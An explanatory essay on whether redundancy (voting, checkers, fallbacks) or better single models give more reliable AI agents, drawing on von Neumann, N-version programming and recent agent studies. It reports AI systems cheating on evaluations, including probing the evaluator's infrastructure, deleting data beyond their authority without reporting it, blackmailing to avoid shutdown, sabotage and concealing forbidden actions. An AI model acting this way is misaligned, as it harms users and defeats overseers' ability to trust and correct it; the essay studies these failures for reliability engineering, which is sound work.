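# When redundancy beats capability as a route to reliable AI behaviour

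## Two ways to reach a low failure rate

Redundancy means giving a system more parts than its job strictly needs, so that it keeps working when a part fails. Airliners have more than one engine, and hospitals keep backup generators. People who build systems on artificial intelligence (AI) can improve the model itself until it rarely fails, or they can use redundancy, taking a model that fails more often and adding components that outvote its bad outputs, stop them, or take over from it. Both approaches aim to lower the failure rate of the whole system, but they differ a good deal in cost and in the assumptions they rest on.

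The choice comes up most often with agents. An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a database or web browser, reads the result, and picks its next action without a person approving each step.

### What counts as a failure

A system's failure rate is the share of tasks on which it does something it must not do or fails to do something it must. Some failures are mistakes, where the model attempts the task and gets it wrong. Others are misbehaviour, where the model takes an action that its developers or users have ruled out, often because it is an easier way to appear successful.

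Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, collect three public cases. A New York City government chatbot gave illegal business advice. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The chatbot's advice looks like a plain mistake. The deletion and the purchase are harder to classify, because the result is the same whether an agent overlooks an instruction or disregards it.

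Testers have measured cheating more directly than any other form of misbehaviour. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates advanced models, published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* in July 2026. AISI defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope, or against its explicit rules, that reaches the goal by a shortcut. Every model examined attempted to cheat in some runs of AISI's hacking tests, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated environment. AISI had accidentally misconfigured one test so that it had no solution, and the model taking it ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation infrastructure.

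*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the testing company Gray Swan's public record of how models behave, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. Other industries aim for far lower failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and the strictest grade of an international standard for industrial safety systems requires a dangerous-failure probability below one in 100,000. These figures use different units, and few AI tasks resemble flying an airliner, but a buyer who needs one failure in 10,000 tasks would still need a rate 800 times lower than 8.0%.

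### Failure per step and failure per task

An agent may take hundreds of steps on one task, so even a low failure rate per step can produce a high failure rate per task. Suppose that each step fails independently with probability ε, and that one failed step ruins the task. Then a task with T steps succeeds with probability (1−ε)^T. At a 1% failure rate per step and 100 steps, this is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the agent fails on nearly two tasks in three. For 99% of 100-step tasks to succeed, the failure rate per step would have to be about 0.01%.

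Small improvements per step therefore make a large difference on long tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) gives the example of raising per-step success from 99% to 99.9%. Over a thousand steps, this increases the chance of finishing from about one in 23,000 to 37%.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, treats the formula as a useful null model (a baseline to compare data with) rather than a confirmed law, which seems right. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) ran nine models on synthetic tasks of increasing length. A constant-rate decline fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models stayed near perfect up to some length and then dropped sharply. Even where the general shape fitted, the rate did not stay constant within a run. On long tasks, mean accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first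 third to 0.44 in the last.

One of Mittal's tasks has the agent follow a hidden chain, where each tool call reveals only the next link. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, completed 87% of eight-step chains. At a constant failure rate per step, it should have completed about 76% of sixteen-step chains, but it completed only 13%. (The reported rates on this task all appear to be multiples of one-fifteenth, so each probably comes from about fifteen runs.) *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports a similar shortfall on different tasks. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33.0% success on tasks four times as long, but it achieved 22.2%. The suggested reason is that an agent that has made a wrong tool call or formed a wrong hypothesis tends to stick with it. Yet the average success rate of the ten models in that study was 50.5% on long tasks and 52.1% on very long ones, so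 assuming a constant failure rate can also underestimate success.

Many of these models are well behind those of late 2026, so their success rates are of little use now. The persistence of errors matters more for choosing a design. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) concludes that, on long tasks, catching and correcting the first error before it compounds matters more than lowering the error rate. This is close to an argument for redundancy, although the same model could in principle be trained to catch its own errors.

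### The two routes

The single-model route lowers the failure rate by making one model better. Developers can train it longer, on better data or at a larger size, or they can improve its alignment, which is how far it pursues what its developers and users intend. Comparisons of redundancy with "capability" sometimes leave out alignment. This is a mistake, because more skill alone does not stop a model from taking a shortcut on a task it could do honestly. AISI found no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable, and concluded that training methods, including alignment training, substantially affect the rate.

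The redundancy route lowers the failure rate by adding components, so that one component's failure does not make the whole system fail. A component is one model, program or checker. Three runs of the same model on the same question count as three components, even though they share every parameter. The central model does not have to change. *The Horizon Gap* partly supports this route. It attributes success on long tasks increasingly to the software around the model rather than to the model itself, but this is a survey's interpretation of the literature, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

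Three structures cover most of what designers do with extra components.

In voting, several components do the same job and the system adopts the answer that most of them give. The components may be repeated runs of one model, different models, or programs written by different teams. Voting needs outputs that a program can compare, such as numbers, labels or moves in a game.

In checking, one component produces an output and a checker accepts or rejects it without producing its own. The checker can be another model, a set of software tests, or a rule that rejects answers in the wrong format. Its miss rate is the share of bad outputs it accepts, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs it rejects. If a model fails on 1% of tasks and the checker misses one in ten bad outputs, bad outputs get through on 0.1% of tasks. The system still has to handle rejected outputs, usually by trying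 again or calling a person.

A system with a fallback switches to something simpler when its main component breaks down or reports low confidence. The fallback might be a short program with fixed rules, a human operator, or a complete stop. Nuclear plants and aircraft have such safe modes. A fallback usually does less than the component it replaces, and it helps only if the system detects the need to switch in time.

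### Why the arithmetic favours redundancy

Take three components that each fail with probability p, and let the majority decide. The vote goes wrong if at least two of them fail. There are three ways for exactly two to fail, depending on which component is the one that gets it right, and each has probability p²(1−p). All three fail with probability p³. If the failures are independent, meaning that knowledge of one component's failure on an input tells nothing about the others, the system's failure rate is

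3p²(1−p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

For p = 1% this comes to 0.0298%, or about one failure in 3,400. The redundancy gain is the failure rate of one component divided by that of the combined system, which is about 34 here. The table shows the same calculation for other values of p, along with the success rate on a 100-step task with and without a vote at every step.

| One component fails | Majority of three fails | Redundancy gain | 100-step success, no vote | 100-step success, vote at each step |
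|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.6% | 1.4 | about 0% | about 0% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 3.6 | 0.003% | 5.8% |
| 1% | 0.03% | 34 | 37% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 0.0003% | 334 | 90% | 99.97% |

For small p the gain is roughly 1/(3p), so it grows as the components improve. Voting helps little when each component fails 30% of the time, doesn't help at 50%, and makes failure more likely above that. The two routes are therefore partly complementary, because improving the model also makes voting more effective, at least while failures stay independent.

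The formula also assumes that any two failures produce a wrong majority. On open-ended questions, two components can give different wrong answers, which don't form a majority. Ferreira (2026), in *Cognitive Cells*, observed this with small language models, whose votes were sometimes more accurate than a simple right-or-wrong formula predicted, because their wrong answers differed.

Layers of protection reduce the failure rate more than votes do, because any single layer can stop the failure. In an example from Dung and Mai's *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), one design has a single safety measure that fails one time in a hundred, and another stacks ten measures that each fail one time in ten. If the ten fail independently, the probability that all ten fail is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. Two such layers would match the single measure. But stacking layers also increases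 false alarms. If each of the ten layers wrongly blocks 1% of good work, also independently, the stack blocks almost 10% of it.

### From vacuum tubes to program versions

The idea that mediocre judges can be reliable as a group goes back at least to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. John von Neumann applied the idea to machines in lectures at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952, which he published in 1956.

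The question that von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, set out to answer was how far one can trust a computer whose every switching element misfires now and then. His basic idea was to feed the same data to several identical machines and accept the result that most of them produce. For three machines with error probability η his calculation contains the expression above, 3η² − 2η³. But he also counted the device that takes the majority, since it too consists of unreliable parts. If that device misfires with probability ε, the error of the whole is

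ε + (1−2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If three machines and the device that takes their majority vote each err independently 1% of the time, the output is wrong 1.03% of the time, slightly worse than one machine with no vote. A system with a single output cannot be more reliable than its last component. Von Neumann also found that if the majority device errs at least one time in six, repeated voting drives the output towards being right only half the time.

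Simple triplication also required too many parts. Each step in a calculation tripled the number, and at 160 steps the count passed von Neumann's figure for the electrons in the universe. He therefore proposed multiplexing, which replaces each wire with a bundle of wires. A signal counts as "yes" when at least 93% of the bundle is active and as "no" when at most 7% is. Extra stages push a drifting bundle back towards fully active or fully inactive. He calculated that a machine with 2,500 vacuum tubes, built from elements that misfire once in 200 operations, would need bundles of 14,000 wires to limit errors to one every eight hours. A quarter more wires would have made it about 1,600 times more reliable, but von Neumann called the technique impractical with the components of his day.

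He assumed that each element misfires independently of the others, but acknowledged that it would be much more realistic to let malfunctions depend on each other and on the state of the network.

The assumption that failures are independent is often tolerable for hardware, because parts wear out at different times. It doesn't hold for copies of a program, which contain the same bugs and return the same wrong answer when given the same input. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis, computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed N-version programming as a remedy in 1978. Several teams write the same program separately from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority output. Chen and Avizienis hoped that teams working separately would seldom make the same error. Later experiments found that separately written programs fail together more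 often than they would if their failures were independent.

### What the arithmetic needs

Designs for voting among language models have inherited both the formula and its assumption of independence. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats errors in repeated runs of a model as statistically independent because each run has its own random seed. Different seeds produce different slips, but they don't prevent an error that the model makes every time. Ferreira compares this to averaging several voltmeters of the same factory model, which cancels the noise in the readings but preserves the calibration error. In *Odds Law* (2026), which links von Neumann's construction and the jury theorem to present AI systems, correlation also caps the gain. The cap can be low. If a tenth of each layer's failures hit all ten layers at once, the stack fails at least 1% of the time and loses its whole advantage over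 the single good layer. The first requirement for redundancy is therefore that failures do not coincide.

Redundancy also needs a reliable way to combine the outputs. Three components that each fail independently 1% of the time, with a voter that errs once in a thousand votes, fail together about 0.13% of the time, mostly because of the voter's errors. When the outputs are numbers, a few lines of ordinary code can count votes with almost no risk of error. When they are paragraphs or long programs, the voter has to judge whether two differently worded answers agree, and if another language model does this, it adds its own failure rate.

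Redundancy also has to be affordable. Three runs cost about three times as much as one, plus the cost of the voter. A designer can spend less by checking only periodically. In Ferreira's version of von Neumann's scheme, r checkers inspect the work every k steps and add roughly r/k to the cost, so three checkers every ten steps add about 30%. The relevant comparison is with the price of a better model. If the cheaper model fails 1% of the time, a model that costs three times as much and fails one fortieth as often is more reliable than three runs of the cheaper one, even if those runs fail independently and the voter never errs.

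## Measure what one model gives, and what training can add

Anyone comparing three runs of a cheap model with one run of a better one needs to know how often each model fails on the work they want done. Public benchmark scores are only partly useful for this. They usually give the share of tasks a model completed in a single run, so they don't show whether it would fail on the same tasks again or how much harm its failures would do.

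### Measuring more than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models to measure these things directly. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released the models between early 2024 and mid-2026. One of the two benchmarks, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The other, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and can issue refunds or change bookings. The group ran each task five times, then repeated the tests with reworded instructions, with deliberate tool faults, and with changed names and data formats.

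The twelve metrics measure consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Consistency is how similarly an agent behaves when it repeats a task. If p_t is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds on task t, then outcome consistency is the average of (2p_t − 1)² over all tasks. A task contributes 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. Other consistency metrics compare the actions an agent takes, their order, and the time and money it spends.

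Robustness is the agent's accuracy under disturbed conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy. Predictability concerns the agent's own estimate of whether it succeeded, and involves two properties that are easy to confuse, calibration and discrimination. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, because its stated confidence matches its success rate. But it has no discrimination, because it reports the same confidence whether it succeeds or fails. A fallback that takes over when the main model reports low confidence depends on discrimination, so good calibration alone isn't enough.

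For the safety measure, a language model judges how often the agent broke set rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how serious each violation was. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look fine in an average.

### Small gains over 24 months

Accuracy rose considerably over the 24 months of releases, but the overall reliability score rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low in every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs differ more. Most models coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but many still had trouble when the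 same request was reworded. Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

Low consistency does have an advantage for a designer considering redundancy. If an agent fails on a task in one run and succeeds in the next, a vote over several runs may correct the failure. The group set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero where possible. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences in the hardware, so runs can differ even without deliberate randomness.

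However, high accuracy guarantees high outcome consistency. An agent that succeeds on 99% of runs must have an outcome consistency of at least (2 × 0.99 − 1)², or 0.96, however its failures are distributed across tasks. The low scores therefore come from agents that still fail often. We can learn little from them about a model that fails once in a thousand tasks, since its outcomes would have to be almost entirely consistent.

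Safety, which the overall score excludes, improved more clearly. The most recent models broke τ-bench's rules much less often than older ones, and the most capable model from each developer broke them least often. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation throughout. For someone mainly worried about forbidden actions, single models have improved more than the overall score suggests.

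The tests can also be wrong. In τ-bench, 24 of the original 50 airline tasks contained errors such as a wrong answer key, and Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. A wrong key marks a correct agent as failing in every run, which looks the same as a persistent model error. Anyone measuring their own baseline should read a sample of the failed runs before counting them.

### Choosing a different model

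The Princeton study covers models only up to mid-2026 and does not test for cheating. Gray Swan measures cheating, which it calls reward hacking, in 20 newer models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios are set in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

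The table shows the cheating rates of nine models. The last column applies the majority formula for three independent runs.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Majority of three independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 0.02% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% | 0.04% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each | 0.5% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 1.8% |
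| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% | 9.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | 68.8% |

Switching from the worst of these models to the best lowers the cheating rate by a factor of 79. No vote could do that for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheats in more than half of its runs. Even for Gemini 4 Neon, a majority vote over three fully independent runs would leave a cheating rate of 1.8%, more than twice that of a single run of GPT-6.2 Astra. A model that cheats in more than about 5.3% of its runs can't match one run of GPT-6.2 Astra by a majority of three, even if the runs are fully independent. So anyone who can change models should consider doing so before designing anything more elaborate.

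Some buyers are not free to switch models. An organisation that has to run a model on its own hardware needs one with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and Faisal reports rates between 16.6% and 44.1% for the four such models on the tracker. Price can also rule out the best models, an issue covered in the comparison of costs.

The ranking is also approximate. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which nearly reaches Gemini 4 Neon's measured rate. An average over 25 scenarios doesn't show where the cheating happens. A model that cheats in every run of one scenario and never in the others averages 4%, and so does a model that cheats in 4% of runs everywhere. The first model is harmless to a buyer whose work doesn't resemble that scenario, but voting would not help a buyer whose work does. Gray Swan publishes its results for each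 environment, so buyers can check where a model cheats.

The best model on one kind of failure may be mediocre on another. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's test of this, according to Faisal, although they cheated more than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. An agent that works on internal files may therefore need a different model from one that reads strangers' emails.

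### What alignment training has changed

Developers can also lower the rate of misbehaviour in a model they already have, and they have done so quickly for some known problems. Anthropic had found that models from several companies sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They used three such dilemmas, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before the extra training, it misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

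The researchers first trained the model on cases like the tests. Claude generated thousands of similar dilemmas, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had refused the unethical option. Training on these 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words) only brought the rate down to 15%. The researchers then had the model write responses that discussed its ethical reasons for refusing, and training on those lowered the rate to about 3%. With 85 million tokens of such data, the rate fell to about 1%.

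They got the same result from three million tokens of quite different material, conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model advises them. The model has no tools and faces no dilemma of its own, so the situation is very unlike the tests. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

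Voting would have achieved much less than training here. At a failure rate of 22%, a majority vote of three independent runs would still fail 12.4% of the time, while the training lowered the rate about twentyfold without raising the cost of each run. *Teaching Claude Why* is therefore good evidence for improving a single model, at least for a failure the developer knows about and can reproduce.

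But a model can do well on a test and still misbehave elsewhere. Training on cases like the tests did not lower misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on ethical advice did better on those audits. Kutasov and colleagues see the same pattern in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. They warn that such training removes little of the misalignment and makes it harder to detect.

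This matters for a buyer who reads developers' safety results. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the company's shorter account of the work, reports a perfect score on the original dilemmas for Claude models since Haiku 4.5, whereas Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed in up to 96% of runs. The improvement is real, but a perfect score on a test that developers have studied for a year is weak evidence of how a model will behave on a new kind of task. It helps to ask whether the developer trained on similar cases, and how the model does on tests the developer did not train for.

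Even a small change of setting can affect how a model behaves. In a variant of the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model then falls back on what it learned from science fiction about how an AI behaves. Companies often give an assistant their own brand name, which could have the same effect. It is unclear whether recent models still react this way, but a company can easily test this by running its tasks under both names.

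### How far the improvement carries over

Poor transfer also occurs outside these dilemmas. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for an Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, concludes that alignment training often generalizes poorly. Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have directed hacking at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. This is a significant admission from the developer, although it is a general judgement and not a measured rate.

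Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents invent training methods for ten failures, including deception and flattery of the user. The best methods significantly reduced the failures, and the improvement held on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in audits over longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers, with up to eight hours each, produced less effective methods.

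These findings conflict less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues picked failures that already had good public benchmarks, so their agents could target a specific failure and measure whether it was gone. Lindsey writes about a model's character in general, including behaviour that has no benchmark yet. The single-model route seems strongest against failures that the developer can name and measure, and much weaker against the rest.

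One difficulty is that the same training can affect models differently. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models, each on documents about a different description of how it should behave, then gave both identical alignment training. The two models ended up with different values. A developer can improve how training carries over by choosing those documents well, and the method substantially reduced misbehaviour in dilemmas like Anthropic's. The result also means that nobody can predict a model's behaviour in new situations from the last stage of its training alone.

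### Waiting for the next version

Most buyers of a closed model benefit from new alignment training only when the developer releases a new version. Waiting for that release is a form of the single-model route, and it does not always work. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

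The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, so a buyer counting on the October release would have waited several more weeks. Catching the problem before release depended on OpenAI's own tests and its willingness to act on them.

AISI's cheating tests show no clear trend of improvement across earlier releases either. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on those tests, GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 54 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 60. These differences are small enough to be chance. A newer model can also be worse in ways that a failure rate doesn't capture. Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor for problems than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a system relies on a checker reading that reasoning, this could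 cancel part of the benefit of upgrading.

It therefore makes sense to measure again after every change of model, on the same tasks as before.

### What to record before adding components

Choosing a design takes more than a single failure rate, because different failures call for different remedies. The record should at least separate mistakes from misbehaviour and note how much harm each failure did. One public collection of user complaints, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, sorts 3,607 reported incidents into finer, overlapping categories. About 43% involve overeagerness, 17% destructive actions and 6% reward hacking, and 3.4% of all incidents count as severe. A language model did the sorting and nobody has verified the reports, so these figures are shares of complaints, not failure rates. Still, a buyer who compares models only by how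 often they cheat may be ignoring most of what goes wrong for users.

Mistakes usually show up when someone compares the output with a known answer. Cheating is harder to count, since a successful cheat passes the test. AISI used a language model to read each run and treats its figures as lower bounds, because that monitor may miss cases. Asking the model afterwards is also unreliable, because models in AISI's tests did not always admit to cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) measures cheating more dependably by planting shortcuts in ordinary programming tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. A company could do the same with a sample of its own tasks.

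The measurement should also match the conditions of use, especially if agents will see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents who saw it still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A model that rarely cheats when tested alone may therefore cheat more often in a system whose components share a record of their work, so keeping the components apart is probably the safer default.

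The last thing to record is the repeat rate, which is the probability that the same model fails a task again, given that it has just failed it. This is more useful than outcome consistency for measuring how far failures repeat, because a task on which the agent always fails has the same outcome consistency as one on which it always succeeds.

Suppose that an agent runs 100 tasks five times each. It fails in all five runs on eight tasks, in one run on ten tasks, and never on the rest. That makes 50 failures in 500 runs, a failure rate of 10%. To find the repeat rate, take each failed run and look at the other four runs of the same task. This gives 200 comparisons, of which 160 find another failure, so the repeat rate is 80%. For five runs per task, the same number follows from the failure rate f and the measured outcome consistency C:

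repeat rate = 1 − 5(1 − C) / (16f).

In the example, C is 0.936, and the formula again gives 80%. So a designer can roughly estimate the repeat rate from published results, if those results include both figures for the same five runs.

Three agents with the same failure rate of 10% can differ widely in what they gain from a vote:

| Where the failures fall | Repeat rate | Majority of three runs fails | Redundancy gain |
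|---|---|---|---|
| Every task fails 10% of the time | 10% | 2.8% | 3.6 |
| 5% of tasks always fail, the others 5.3% of the time | 53% | 5.8% | 1.7 |
| 10% of tasks always fail, the others never | 100% | 10% | 1 |

In the bottom row, the buyer pays for three runs and gets the reliability of one. Only a better model, or a component that fails on different tasks, would help. In the middle row, voting removes most of the occasional failures, but even with more runs it can't bring the failure rate below the 5% that always recur.

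The repeat rate can also change with the wording of the task. Many models in the Princeton study were sensitive to rewording, so it helps to measure the rate once with identical instructions and once with different phrasing for each run. If the second rate is much lower, varying the phrasing is an easy way to make a vote more effective. Each type of failure needs its own repeat rate, because a model may make random mistakes when adding up a bill but take the same forbidden shortcut every time one is available.

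## Find out whether components fail together: programs written by people

The repeat rate describes several runs of one model. A designer who combines different components, such as models from three companies, also needs to know how often one fails on an input where another has failed. Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when N-version programming was already in use. The Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling the slats and flaps on its wings. Swedish State Railways used two such programs to control traffic around Gothenburg, and signals turned red if the programs disagreed. Some people expected voting to replace much of the usual testing.

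These plans relied on separately written programs failing independently. In 1986, John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, tested that assumption statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Other researchers repeated the test in 2026 with AI coding agents.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

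Nine students at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine each wrote the same program from one specification. The program was part of a simplified anti-missile system that came from an aerospace company. It reads up to 100 radar points, tests fifteen conditions (such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius), and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson corrected ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment had exposed. They told the students not to discuss the work, and answered questions only by email to avoid giving anyone extra hints.

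To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random test cases. Each program got a different set, because a common set could have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a "gold" program that had already gone through several million tests. Each run produced 241 true-or-false values, and a single wrong value counted as a failure. They estimated that the million inputs, which represented unusual radar events, would correspond to about twenty years of operation.

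Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 failed on fewer than one input in a thousand. The worst failed 9,656 times, on just under 1% of inputs. If the versions had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times, but this happened 1,255 times. At least three versions failed together on 704 inputs, when fewer than one such input would be expected if failures were independent. Eight versions failed together on two inputs.

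The formal test works as follows. Let P be the probability, under independence, that more than one version fails on an input. It equals one minus the probability that none fails, minus the probability that exactly one does. Over n inputs, the number K of joint failures should then be close to nP, and the statistic

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1−P))

measures how far K lies from that expectation. A value above 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99% level, and Knight and Leveson got 100.51.

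A shared education doesn't explain the result. One Virginia version failed on 71 inputs, and two Irvine versions also failed on all 71.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more versions. Some of the faults confined to one version were slips, such as a wrong array index that made the version fail 1,297 times. The recurring faults were generally more obscure. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but not at the limited precision their programs used. When three points lie on a straight line, the angle at one of them can be either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these cases. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and both versions failed on all 37 of those inputs. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the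 programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry rather than the specification.

Voting still helped considerably. Based on the published counts, a majority vote among three randomly chosen versions would fail about 19 times less often than an average version. If the versions had failed independently, it would have failed about 640 times less often.

### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph criticised the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson quoted these objections and answered each one in their 1990 paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

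The critics also objected to the quality of the work. They wrote of a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and thought 200 test cases far too few. Knight and Leveson answered that the 200 cases were only an entry requirement, applied after the students had done their own testing. Their versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an experiment by Kelly, although his 100 test inputs may have been unusually hard. Professionals might not have made more varied mistakes, either. One Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by a Virginia student with none.

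The critics also pointed to their own experiment, in which six teams wrote flight-control software in six programming languages. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. But a vote compares outputs, and two different faults can produce wrong outputs on the same input. Knight and Leveson found no sign that the study had tested for independence. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, so the teams had less freedom to write different programs.

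Joseph's objection to the definition of failure is stronger. Knight and Leveson counted a voting system as failed whenever a majority of its versions failed, even if their wrong answers differed and so could not form a majority. They replied that a system also fails if it gives no answer when one is needed. Which definition is better depends on the application. A railway can turn its signals red when versions disagree, but an anti-missile system cannot safely do nothing.

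Knight and Leveson seem to have had the stronger case. A NASA-led group that included Kelly collected similar data from 20 versions, written at four universities with methods close to those the critics recommended, and also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than calculations assuming independence would suggest, not that it fails.

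### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee published an explanation before the full results came out. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) starts from the idea that some inputs are harder than others for almost everyone. Different teams might write many different programs from the same specification, and the difficulty θ(x) of an input x is the share of those possible programs that fail on it. The average of θ(x) over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, is the failure rate p of an average program.

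Now let two teams work with no contact at all. On a particular input x, both versions fail with probability θ(x)². To get the overall probability of a joint failure, average this over the inputs. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so

probability that both fail = p² + Var(θ).

Independence predicts only p². The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

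Suppose that versions fail on 1% of inputs overall, but all the failures fall within one tenth of the inputs. On those hard inputs, each version fails 10% of the time, independently of the others. Two versions then fail together on 0.1 × 0.1², or 0.1%, of all inputs, which is ten times the 0.01% expected if failures were independent across all inputs. A majority of three fails on 0.28% of inputs, so the redundancy gain is 3.6, compared with 34 under full independence.

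The teams in this model are perfectly isolated, and on any given input their versions fail independently. Across inputs, though, their failures are dependent, because one version's failure is evidence that the input is hard. In the example, once one version has failed, the chance that a second fails on the same input rises from 1% to 10%. The repeat rate measures the same thing for runs of a model. Isolating teams or using models from different companies therefore doesn't by itself make failures independent.

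The structure of a program can also concentrate failures on a few inputs. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes a mechanism called error masking. If a program raises an alarm when any of several conditions is true, a fault in one condition can affect the alarm only when all the others are false. Unrelated faults in two versions can therefore show on the same inputs. If such inputs make up 1% of the total and the faults are otherwise independent, the versions fail together 100 times as often as independence predicts. The interceptor program contains many steps of this kind, and Bishop thinks it could be something of a worst case. Other programs may therefore show a weaker effect, but the mechanism supports Knight and Leveson's point that different faults can cause joint failures.

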